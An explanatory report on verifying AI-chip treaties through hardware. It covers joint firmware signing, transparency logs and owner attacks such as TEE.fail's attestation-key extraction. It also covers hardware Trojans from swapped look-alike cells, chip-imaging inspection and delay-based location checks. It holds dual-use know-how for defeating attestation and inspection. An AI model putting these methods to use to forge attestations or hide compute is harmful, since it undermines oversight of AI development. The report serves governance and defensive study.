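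In a research design by Petrie and Aarne, a security processor would accept a firmware update only if enough stakeholders from a fixed list signed it. Different kinds of update could need different approvals, so a fix to a cooling routine might need fewer signatures than a change to the job log. These two functions would have to run in separate firmware with reliable barriers between them, or a vendor could hide a change to the log in a cooling update. An update could also change the rules for approving later updates, and such an update should need the broadest approval.

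Caliptra has only two signing roles, vendor and owner, so two states would have to share the owner's role. The ownership specification suggests that a signing service could handle agreement among several parties, and leaves a third layer of signatures for later. Such a service could hold the owner's key and use it only when both states approved. The states could instead use a threshold scheme, in which each holds part of the key and neither can sign alone. Caliptra 2.x also requires two kinds of signature from the owner, so one state could hold the ECDSA key and the other the ML-DSA key. Splitting the keys this way would need no new hardware, but it would give up the protection of having two algorithms, since anyone who broke ECDSA could forge one state's approval.

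A public log would let the vendor keep signing firmware but make it harder to sign in secret. The vendor would enter the hash of every signed image in a list that anyone can copy. The log combines all its entries into a single hash, which changes if any entry is removed or altered. Proving that an image is in a log of one million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-384. Inspectors could reject any report whose measurements were missing from the log, and this would work on existing chips if the vendor cooperated. The chip would have to check the proof at boot to prevent unlogged firmware from running. The log's operator might show different lists to different people, so both states would need to keep copies and compare them. Even a complete log would not reveal a hidden function in the firmware, because it contains only hashes.

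Source review could reveal a deliberate flaw in the firmware. If the build were reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file, each state could compile the reviewed code and check that the file's hash matched the one in the log. Caliptra's code is already public, but NVIDIA and Huawei would have to disclose the source code of their closed firmware, perhaps to a small group of reviewers in a guarded room. Reviewers could still miss a deliberate flaw that looked like an ordinary mistake.

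Baker and colleagues consider key revocation necessary if the inspecting state does not trust the chip's designer. Revoking the vendor's key would end the vendor's sole authority only if another signer could take over, and on a Caliptra chip the vendor's key hashes are permanently set at manufacture. New chips could be made with a jointly controlled key instead of the vendor's. For chips already in use, the states would have to add an owner's signature where the hardware allows it, or rely on logs and review.

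A log combined with source review is the easiest place to start, since it needs cooperation from vendors but no new silicon. It would expose a secret firmware version only after somebody had measured that version. An inspecting state would need a signature of its own to stop such a version from running.

### An urgent patch with three signers

Suppose an inspected state contains 20,000 accelerators made by a domestic company. The company discovers that host software can alter the job log, and it signs a patch on day 3. Under the treaty, the inspected and inspecting states must also sign the patch. They each take 14 days, working in parallel, to review the source, compile it and compare the hashes, so the patch has all three signatures on day 17.

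During those 14 days, the operator can keep the chips running, but the inspectors cannot rely on the logs. At the speed used in the earlier example of compute accounting, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the unverified work could reach:

20,000 chips × 1,209,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁵ operations

That equals the threshold at which the European Union places extra obligations on a model. The operator could shut the chips down instead and lose 6.72 million chip-hours, worth about $13 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The review also creates a security risk, because the inspecting state has to learn about the flaw to examine the patch and would know for two weeks how to attack its rival's chips.

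A veto could mean many more lost chip-hours. If the chips stayed off, every 30 days of refusal would lose another 14.4 million. The inspecting state might refuse a patch because it had found suspicious code or because it wanted a concession in another dispute, and the inspected state might not be able to tell which. The treaty could allow automatic approval after 30 days without a specific objection, but then a patch with a hidden function would be approved if inspectors didn't find the function in that time.

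Requiring any two of the three signatures would avoid the deadlock but remove the protection, because the company and its own government could supply both signatures without the inspecting state.

| Who must sign | Can the company and its government act alone? | Can the inspecting state block a patch? | Can one lost key stop updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any two of the three | Yes | No | No |
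| Company and both states | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both states, without the company | No | Yes | Yes |

The last rule would prevent the company from blocking a patch by withholding its signature, but the states would still need the company's engineers to write the patch.

Losing a key is unlikely in any one year but harder to dismiss over a long treaty. If each of the three signers had a 1% chance per year of losing its key, the chance of at least one loss in ten years would be:

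1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

If a signer lost its key, the chips would keep running their current firmware, but nobody could install the next patch. Each signer could reduce this risk by dividing its key among five officials so that any three could sign. With Caliptra's ownership system, the states could also recover from losing the owner's firmware-signing key by using the ownership key to install a new one. If they lost only the ownership key, they could keep signing updates but could not change the signing key or release the chip. If they lost both, only the vendor's override could restore updates, and the states might have disabled it to protect their veto.

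## How well do these blocks resist an owner who holds the hardware?

Joint control over firmware signatures works only if the chip enforces it. An inspected state owns its accelerators, keeps them for years in buildings it controls, and can send any of them to an expert laboratory. If the laboratory can extract a chip's device identity key or make the chip run unapproved firmware, the state can bypass the signature requirement.

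### What the vendors promise to resist

NVIDIA's threat model for the H100, as Gu and colleagues describe it, allows the attacker to control the host, rewrite the firmware in the board's flash memory and tap the connection between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU die and its main memory sit together in a sealed package, and NVIDIA excludes attackers who open it and probe the connections inside, because it considers such attacks highly impractical. It therefore protects the GPU's memory with access controls alone, whereas CPU makers also encrypt the memory of a confidential virtual machine. A laboratory that got inside the package without damaging it could find model weights and data unencrypted.

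The exclusion makes sense for a cloud, where a rogue technician would have to take an expensive GPU out of service and would probably destroy it. But a state that owned 50,000 accelerators could afford to ruin 100 of them in a laboratory. It would lose 0.2% of its fleet, or $3 million at the price of $30,000 that Baker and colleagues use for an H100.

| Action by the owner | Vendors' position | Under a treaty |
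|---|---|---|
| Run malicious software on the host | Covered | Expected |
| Tap the link between CPU and GPU | Covered by NVIDIA | Expected |
| Tap the CPU's memory | Excluded by Intel and AMD | Cheap enough for a hobbyist |
| Open the GPU package | Excluded by NVIDIA | Plausible for a state laboratory |
| Block or refuse attestation requests | Excluded | A simple way to hide a violation |

Vendors leave out the last item because an operator can always switch off its own machines, but inspectors could not ignore it. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that a state refusing to cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

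### The security record

Most published attacks come from academics and independent researchers, so the public record shows only the minimum a state could do. Baker and colleagues consider that record mixed at best. They cite failures of secure boot at Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA, and a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel Trusted Platform Module with a high security certification. One expert told them that researchers had broken every hardware security module they could obtain. However, secure boot on iPhones has improved since the early 2010s, when people often bypassed it, and publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date.

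Baker and colleagues also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across Intel and AMD confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. A newer Intel count (2026) covers firmware flaws from 2023 to 2025 and shows who found them.

| Firmware | AMD: found internally | AMD: found by outsiders | Intel: found internally | Intel: found by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 36 | 19 | 26 | 5 |
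| Root of trust | 72 | 13 | 12 | 0 |

Intel is comparing itself with a competitor, and the difference in flaw counts is hard to interpret because AMD's security processor does more jobs than Intel's and a company that searches harder will report more flaws. Even so, by Intel's count, two experienced companies were still finding dozens of flaws in the parts of their chips that are supposed to be most secure.

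These counts are for CPUs. In its summary of 2024, Intel also counted 18 vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's GPU products, all rated high severity. That figure does not show how many affected the security processors.

A flaw can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026) describes five AMD hardware flaws from Intel's point of view. Researchers disclosed one in 2024 that affected processors dating back to 2006. Another, present in five generations of chips, could have let an attacker install CPU microcode (a processor's low-level instructions) that AMD had never approved. A state that found such a flaw first could keep it secret for years.

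Intel itself found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it fixed in 2024. Bryant presents this as a sign of good internal testing, but Baker and colleagues see it as consistent with a complaint from academics that chip makers rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. They noted in 2025 that NVIDIA had no bug bounty program to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and that companies with such programs rarely offered more than $100,000 for even the worst hardware flaw. A government that wanted a flaw for its own use could easily pay more.

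### Physical attacks on the CPU

NVIDIA's confidential computing needs a confidential virtual machine on the host's CPU, and an owner can attack that CPU cheaply. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from an Intel server whose security status was fully up to date. They needed physical access to the server, control of its operating system, and less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had estimated that a comparable setup would cost around $170,000. With the key, they could sign reports for confidential virtual machines that did not exist. They also extracted a signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server CPUs.

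The attackers passed the check by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, while their programs ran without any protection. They did not need a key from the GPU to do this.

This undermines much of the workload evidence that researchers hope to collect. For instance, someone with an Intel CPU's attestation key could put false hashes of the model and data in a PAL\*M report. The attack does not affect reports that depend only on the GPU's own key, such as a daily inventory check with confidential computing off. It also does not affect Huawei's GuardAIn checks, which do not rely on the host CPU.

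The CPU makers did not treat the result as a defect. Intel (2025) repeated that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix for the same reason, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on an earlier attack that required access to the motherboard. AMD does sometimes issue fixes for physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025, issued as an extra precaution, for a physical attack that could have let someone run their own code on the company's security processor. When a flaw requires only administrator rights, as in AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, the company treats it as an ordinary vulnerability and schedules fixes.

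Vulnerability counts also depend on which attacks are considered in scope. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel did not assign TEE.fail a CVE identifier, so a count of published vulnerabilities can omit an attack that completely defeats attestation.

The closest civilian parallel to a treaty is a blockchain network that anyone can join by presenting a valid attestation, wherever the machine is. The machine's owner may be the attacker and may profit from cheating. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator in one such network could steal the network's configuration secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection. Because people can do this with $1,000, inspectors should assume that a state can too.

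### Flaws that no update can fix

A chip maker can replace most firmware with a signed update, but not the boot ROM, the read-only code that runs first, because the factory builds it into the chip. A patch to the next layer of firmware cannot remove a flaw in the ROM, since the ROM runs before that layer and controls whether it loads. An attacker who exploits the flaw may have control before any patched code starts.

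Apple has had ROM flaws of this sort, as Baker and colleagues note, and so has Caliptra. Patches to other components can still make a ROM flaw harder to reach. For example, the attack on Caliptra's ROM starts from compromised firmware on a neighboring processor, so fixing bugs in that firmware makes the attack harder.

Other hardware has the same limitation. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption in its current CPUs through a microcode update. Companies also leave some flaws unfixed by choice or necessity. In its report for 2024, Intel claimed that AMD had 78 vulnerabilities with no fix planned, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Intel roasts AMD and Nvidia in its latest product security report*. A cloud customer may be able to rent a newer machine, but two states would have to accept a publicly known flaw until the inspected state replaced its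 chips, at great expense.

### Why one stolen key matters more under a treaty

A thief who extracts one device identity key in a cloud can impersonate one machine, but must then trick customers into sending data to the false machine. The cloud company has a strong incentive to look for the theft, and once someone notices it, the chip maker can revoke the key's certificate. Under a treaty, the owner would be the one extracting the key, so nobody on site would report it. Inspectors would have to detect the extraction even though answers signed with the key would look plausible.

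The damage from a stolen key depends partly on how the verifier works. If it checks only for a certificate from the maker, the owner could use one key to attest any number of machines. If inspectors keep a register in which each identity appears once, the owner can use the key to remove only one accelerator from supervision. In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, that is 0.01% of the computing power.

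But a few chips can matter for reasons other than their computing power. They could pass training updates between clusters that inspectors believe to be separate. The inspected state could also use a single key to impersonate a chip in a joint evaluation, read the inspecting state's encrypted test questions, and train its models to pass. Revoking the key later would not make the questions secret again.

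### Registers, seals and cameras

Some blockchain network operators responded to TEE.fail by checking where a machine is, or by accepting only listed CPUs at sites known to be secure. Inspectors could keep a similar register of accelerators and host CPUs. However, the commercial lists work because users trust the companies that run those sites. Under a treaty, the site belongs to the inspected state, so inspectors would also need evidence about what happens to the hardware inside.

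Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses at nuclear facilities, with inspectors checking the recordings on site. Data centers already have security cameras, but a treaty would need ones that the operator could not secretly alter. Servers could also have tamper-evident enclosures, with inspectors examining a random sample. The enclosure should cover the whole server, since TEE.fail shows that an attacker can obtain a CPU's key without opening the CPU.

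A seal cannot undo anything that happened before inspectors applied it. A state that had owned a chip for three years might already have copied its key, and the seal would then protect a compromised chip. Inspectors could partly address this in two ways. On chips that allow it, such as those with Caliptra, they could watch the owner create a new identity key. For new chips, they could track a random sample from the factory to destruction. Baker and colleagues propose this tracking mainly to prevent hidden clusters.

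Seals would be hard to maintain because staff at a large data center regularly open servers to replace failed parts, and every repair would break a seal. Inspectors might have to watch repairs by camera or register each repaired server again. The inspected state would also worry that inspectors might steal secrets or sabotage equipment. Nuclear inspectors face similar suspicion, and representatives of the host state accompany them continuously.

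### Is it enough to detect large-scale tampering?

Making a chip that no state laboratory can break may be impossible. Ansari argues that a treaty should aim for the kind of assurance the IAEA provides, in which a state that tampers runs a serious risk of discovery, rather than require such a chip. Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is enough for checking past and present use, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices undetected.

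Random inspection shows why numbers matter. Suppose inspectors examine 300 accelerators from a cluster of 10,000:

| Chips with tampering | Chance of finding at least one, if every examination is reliable | Chance if examiners miss half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 14% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Even mediocre examiners would almost certainly catch a state that tampered with 500 chips, but they would probably miss one that tampered with ten. This calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the sample, that the operator cannot swap chips before the inspectors arrive, and that tampering leaves a trace. If a laboratory found a way to copy keys without leaving a trace, a larger sample would not help.

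Staff could also provide evidence of tampering. A large program would need engineers to find the flaws and technicians to work on the hardware, and Baker and colleagues point out that any of them might talk. A program that involves ten chips and a few carefully chosen staff is less likely to be exposed this way.

Petrie and Aarne write that tamper evidence discourages a covert adversary, who wants to cheat without getting caught, but does little against an overt one, who is ready to leave the treaty openly. If a state promised that its chips would never perform a certain kind of training, the hardware would have to disable itself when someone interfered with it. A treaty that promised only early warning of a violation would not need self-disabling hardware.

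The argument for tolerating small-scale tampering is therefore strongest for limits on total computation, where ten unsupervised chips make almost no difference, and weak where a single chip holds a secret worth stealing. An inspecting state could reduce that risk by keeping its secret test questions off the inspected state's hardware. Baker and colleagues describe small trusted clusters for running such tests. The inspecting state would supply and guard the computers, and the inspected state would control what information left the building.

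## Can a state confirm that a rival's chip matches its published design?

Seals and inspections can help prevent an owner from tampering with a sound chip, but they don't protect against a flaw the designer built in. If Huawei published the complete design of an Ascend accelerator's root of trust and American inspectors found nothing wrong with it, they would still need to confirm that the chips in a Chinese data center matched that design. Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with NVIDIA GPUs in Texas.

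Most research on malicious chips assumes an honest designer and a factory that might alter the design. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, explicitly excludes untrusted design owners. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors who distrust the designer must check both that the chip matches the design and that the design has no backdoor.

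### What a dishonest designer could hide

Engineers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan. For example, a Trojan could make the circuit that checks firmware signatures also accept any firmware that contains a secret 256-bit number. The circuit would still behave correctly in every ordinary test, and nobody could find the number by trying all the possibilities.

The chip could also contain a faithful copy of the published root of trust that answers every attestation request, while an unpublished circuit elsewhere on the chip controls which firmware runs. Even if the chip matches its design exactly, the factory might have kept a copy of its private keys.

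Attestation cannot rule out any of these. A report contains measurements of firmware and settings, not of circuits, and the chip's own circuits compute and sign it. A chip with a Trojan can report the approved hash while running something else, and a signature made with a copied key is mathematically valid.

Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan outside the laboratory. This is weak evidence that none exist, since a good Trojan escapes notice. A chip maker that controls firmware signing can also cheat more easily through firmware than through a hardware Trojan, so Trojans would become more attractive if a treaty took that control away. Ansari considers a backdoor added during design, packaging or manufacture a more serious threat from states than physical attacks on finished chips, because it can spread through an entire production run.

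### Working backward from the silicon

A chip's design takes several forms. Engineers describe its behavior in a hardware description language (HDL). Software turns this description into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, the geometric drawing that the factory follows. An inspection would reverse the process:

1. The designer discloses the HDL, netlist and layout.
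2. Inspectors choose chips at random, open the packages, remove the layers one by one and photograph them with a scanning electron microscope. This destroys the chips.
3. They compare the photographs with the layout.
4. They check that the layout matches the netlist and that the netlist matches the HDL.
5. They review the HDL for backdoors.

For the fourth step, inspectors could run the design software again and compare the results. But Baker and colleagues note that the software may give a different result each time, and that running it on a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Their list of open research problems includes matching a scanned layout to its HDL.

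Companies would resist the first step, disclosing their designs, because the designs are valuable, although Baker and colleagues cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips. Without disclosure, inspectors would have little to compare the photographs with. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) explains that most methods for detecting Trojans do not work on chips bought on the open market, because the buyer has no trusted reference model.

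### How well does imaging work?

The best public test covers chips much smaller and older than AI accelerators. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four chips from successive manufacturing generations. Because one team could not alter the finished chips, it made ten changes to each chip's design files instead, adding or replacing logic cells, the standard building blocks that contain the gates. A second team photographed the chips and searched for mismatches with the files without knowing where the changes were.

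| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area examined | 2.1 mm² | 1.8 mm² | 1.1 mm² | 1.0 mm² |
| Logic cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Changes found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The second team found every added cell but missed three replaced ones on the 28 nm chip. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, one speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nm. The researchers expected a clean room and a specialized microscope to improve the results.

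An H100 die measures 814 mm². At the speed of the 28 nm scan, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph a single layer of it. The H100's smaller features would require sharper images and more time, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by working in parallel, with a separate copy of the chip for each layer and many electron beams per microscope, but this would use up more chips and require more advanced equipment.

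The academic literature is not a firm base for such a program. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from hardware and found a widening gap between academic work and modern chips. They could reproduce the key results for only seven of the 30 published sets of tools and data. But government laboratories may be well ahead of the published work, because the necessary equipment costs millions of dollars and most practical use is in national security and supply-chain checks.

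X-rays can reveal a chip's structure in three dimensions without removing its layers. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes images with a resolution of 4 nm, fine enough for advanced chips. But the sample was a fragment less than 5 micrometers wide, and the X-rays came from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. An earlier instrument at the institute, described in *LamNI*, can scan flat chips without cutting out a fragment. It imaged a region about 49 micrometers square at a resolution of 18.9 nm, so covering 1 mm² would take roughly 410 scans. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that these methods are too slow for large-scale inspection.

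A cheaper method works on chips in finished products. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) uses a modified digital camera to photograph chips through the back with infrared light, which passes through silicon. The images show only larger features, so Huang combines them with electronic self-tests. Inspectors could use this method to screen many chips for a missing block or the wrong die, but they would not see a changed gate.

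### Gates that look identical

Better microscopes would not fix every failure. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the images from the four chips and found pairs of cells that do different things but look almost the same. In three of the four generations, some pairs had identical patterns of vias, the tiny vertical connections that the researchers used to tell cells apart. Most of these pairs were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it.

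To show the danger of tampering with a chip's layout, researchers altered the layout of Ibex, a small open-source RISC-V processor. In the 28 nm version, they swapped two cells without moving any wires. The processor then treated every program as fully privileged, which would let an attacker bypass secure boot and read secret keys. The researchers simulated the altered processor but did not manufacture it. This Trojan is always active, so someone testing whether the processor refuses forbidden operations could notice it. A Trojan that waited for a secret trigger would be harder to find but would need more changes.

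A designer can make swapped cells detectable by leaving out cell types that look alike. When the researchers redesigned the 28 nm processor without the nine cell types that formed indistinguishable pairs, its area increased by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A treaty could require this for security blocks, but it would not help with existing chips because the change must be made before manufacture. It also would not stop a factory from changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, which can alter a circuit without visibly changing its shape. Special imaging can reveal some of these changes, but it would be expensive to apply to a whole chip.

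### Checking only the security block

Inspectors could save most of this effort by examining only the root of trust. A block like Caliptra should cover less than 1 mm² of a large chip, so photographing one layer of it would take about a day and a half at the speed of the 28 nm scan. Its design would also be far easier to review. Petrie and Aarne warn that spreading security functions throughout the accelerator, which might make them harder for an attacker to disable, would also make them harder for outsiders to audit.

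Even a flawless block depends on its connections to the rest of the chip:

| Connection | What a dishonest designer could do |
|---|---|
| Start-up control | Let another processor start before the block has checked its firmware |
| Firmware path | Send the block one version to measure and run another |
| Key storage | Give a second circuit access to the secret |
| Debug signal | Tell the block that debugging is off when it is on |
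| Source of random noise | Supply numbers that the designer can predict |

To rule out a decoy, inspectors would have to trace the wires from the block to every processor it is supposed to control, and confirm that nothing else can start those processors. An NVIDIA GPU may have dozens of these processors. The wires run through metal layers above the logic cells and may cross much of the die. Puschner and colleagues photographed only the lowest part of each chip, where the cells are, so their method would not reveal a false connection in the metal layers.

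Inspectors could also load unsigned firmware and see whether the chip rejects it. This would expose a crude decoy but not a hidden circuit that takes over only after a secret signal.

### How many chips would inspectors need?

If a fraction f of a large stock of chips is altered and inspectors choose n of them at random, their chance of including at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, as in the earlier example of tampering by an owner. At $30,000 per chip, the inspectors would destroy $9 million worth of accelerators. Photographing one layer of a 1 mm² block in each chip would take 10,800 hours of microscope time, or 45 days with ten microscopes. Photographing one layer of every full die would take more than 1,000 years of microscope time.

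Here too, the inspected state could keep inspectors from examining any altered chips by hiding or swapping them. To keep the sample random, inspectors would need a complete register of the chips, a draw that neither state could influence, and immediate custody of the selected chips.

They also have to recognize an altered chip when they see one. If each examination has a probability d of detecting the change, the formula becomes:

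1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

If dust or blurred images hide half the changes, d is 0.5 and inspectors need about 600 chips to restore the 95% chance. But that number assumes that each miss is independent. If a Trojan uses cells that look identical to the original ones, the microscope will miss it on every chip, so d is zero and examining more chips does not help.

A Trojan in the main design is in some ways easier to find, because the factory uses the same set of masks, the templates for printing circuits, for every chip in a run. Inspecting one chip would be enough, provided that the images could show the Trojan. A state that wanted to alter only 1% of its chips would need a second set of masks or some other special process, which would cost money and involve more people. The large sample is mainly meant to catch such special batches.

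### Watching the factory

Inspectors could try to prevent a substitution by overseeing production. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the greatest risk of hardware Trojans in the early stages of design and manufacturing. Inspectors would have few factories to watch, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging used for frontier accelerators, and only three companies make their high-bandwidth memory. The paper proposes tracking each new chip from fabrication to installation. This would be harder if a state made the chips in its own factories, where it could restrict what inspectors saw.

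A carefully designed layout can still be altered. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 designers in total tried to protect 7 nm layouts against three experts who inserted Trojans. Even highly optimized layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

Inspectors would also have to watch the keys being created, because even a perfect image of a chip would not show whether someone had copied its key into a file. They would need to examine any factory equipment that generates keys. If the chip generates its own key, they would have to trust its random number generator. A dishonest designer could build one whose output passes statistical tests for randomness but can be computed from the chip's serial number and a secret only the designer knows.

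Both states could instead contribute to the key. On a Caliptra-based chip, each state could supply one of the two random values that an owner can add after manufacture. Inspectors would have to enter their state's value with their own equipment and confirm that the chip has no hidden circuit that leaks that value.

### Can AI make design review practical?

Reviewing a chip design takes people a long time. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) cites industry estimates that verification can take 80% of the effort of designing a chip, and that the share of chips that work the first time is at its lowest since 2004. Verification engineers are mostly looking for accidental errors in their own company's design, while an inspecting state would be looking for deliberate errors in a rival's.

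Baker and colleagues suggested in 2025 that AI could make formal verification cheaper and extend it to more complex designs. AI systems have since become much better at reviewing code and writing proofs that a computer can check. Such proofs suit a treaty because each state can verify them with its own proof checker, a much smaller program than the AI, instead of trusting the AI that wrote them.

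For a root of trust, the states might want to prove that the private key K does not affect any output except signatures:

out(K₁, x) = out(K₂, x) for all keys K₁ and K₂ and all other inputs x

Here "out" means every output of the block except signatures. A proof would rule out every hidden circuit that leaks the key through those outputs, including one with a secret trigger, which testing would probably miss. But signatures must depend on the key, and a dishonest designer could leak it through the random numbers that some signature schemes use. The states would need a separate proof to rule that out, and others for secure boot and debugging. The formula also does not cover circuits that leak the key through their power use.

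AI code review is useful but less conclusive. The agents that MacDonald and colleagues tested on Caliptra found many real flaws but missed half of the known ones. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey with a case study on an open-source NVIDIA accelerator design, finds that AI speeds up the work but that engineers should check its output with simulation and formal reasoning. The survey also cites programs that use language models to design hardware Trojans, so AI would also help dishonest designers.

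AI makes it more realistic to review a small security block completely, and may help with parts of a larger accelerator. It helps less with checking that the physical chip matches the published design, and a proof about the published HDL is of little use if the chip contains a different circuit. Image-recognition software could reduce false alarms in that check, but no software can distinguish two cells whose images show no difference.

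### Avoiding a jointly trusted chip

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) that no single technique gives enough protection. They propose combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and having neutral organizations carry them out. Other researchers try to avoid needing a chip that both states trust.

One way is for each state to rely on its own hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspecting state could buy computers from suppliers it trusts, or run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers and compare the answers. The comparison would reveal a Trojan that changed the result on one device, unless the suppliers had coordinated.

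*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies this idea to a data center's external connections, where a gateway would handle the traffic.

1. It overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could hide a message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry one.
2. A processor that the inspecting state trusts hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to that state.
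3. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any computation, gives the inspected state a copy of those hashes. It can check that they are correct and that nothing else has leaked.
4. Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes, and the inspected state must supply the original data to a secure facility that re-runs the declared work.

The gateway needs random numbers for the first step, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Each state therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's. They then reveal the numbers, a and b, and combine them bit by bit:

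r = a ⊕ b

The result is unpredictable as long as one of the states chose its number at random. Spot-checking records is also much cheaper than spot-checking chips, because nobody has to destroy an accelerator. If the inspected state had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

Nobody has built the full device, but the researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The device would make it harder to get the results of a prohibited job out of the data center, but it would not directly detect the job. An operator could still hide data in a model's answers, because re-running the model does not always reproduce them exactly. The researchers estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough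 to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They think reproducing the answers more exactly could reduce this leak.

The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway, so inspectors would have to guard against radio transmitters and signals sent through power lines. It leaves the secure facility as a separate problem. The inspecting state must trust the computers there to re-run the work correctly, and the inspected state must trust them not to reveal its data.

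## Have governments already relied on these security blocks?

Governments have so far made little use of signed reports from accelerators. They have come closest in export control, where the United States wants to know whether NVIDIA GPUs sold to other countries end up in China. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that people are smuggling computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

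### Timing a signed reply

A location check adds a clock to the usual attestation exchange. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a nonce and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance d:

d ≤ v(t − p) / 2

Here t is the total time, p is the shortest time in which the chip can sign, and v is the speed of the signal, about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. Suppose a reply takes 6 milliseconds and signing takes at least 5. The signal then spent at most 1 millisecond traveling to the chip and back, so the chip is within 100 km of the server. A cautious verifier would use the speed of radio signals in air, about 300 km per millisecond, and get a limit of 150 km.

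The owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. Forwarding the nonce to a chip in another country also takes time, so a relay makes the chip look farther away. The weak point is p. If the owner found a way to make the chip sign in 3 milliseconds instead of 5, the chip in this example could be 300 km away by fiber while appearing to be within 100 km. An owner who had copied the chip's key could put an ordinary computer next to the landmark server to sign replies, and send the chip anywhere.

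In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), Dorsey reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that these checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, which is most of what export control needs, but not to distinguish a declared data center from an undeclared one across the road, as a treaty might require.

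A treaty would also complicate the choice of landmark. The server has to be near the data center to give a tight limit, so it would be on the inspected state's territory. Inspectors would need to be sure that nobody had moved it.

### NVIDIA's fleet software

NVIDIA already has a tool that could support such checks: Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that collects attestation reports from data-center GPUs. It began as a voluntary product, which NVIDIA described as "opt-in". When the company announced it in December 2025, it would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The service became generally available in May 2026.

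On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for non-U.S. "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It gave no start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin 2026) reports that the service monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will continue to inspect customers' sites. The 100,000 GPUs are a small part of the world's supply, since O'Gara and colleagues gave about the same number for a single developer's training hardware.

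The service infers location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Neither necessarily involves a timed reply signed by the GPU. The telemetry comes from software on a server that the operator controls, and the service cannot attest Hopper GPUs. For a fleet of H100s, the location evidence may therefore consist only of data reported by the operator's own computers, which explains why NVIDIA still wants site visits.

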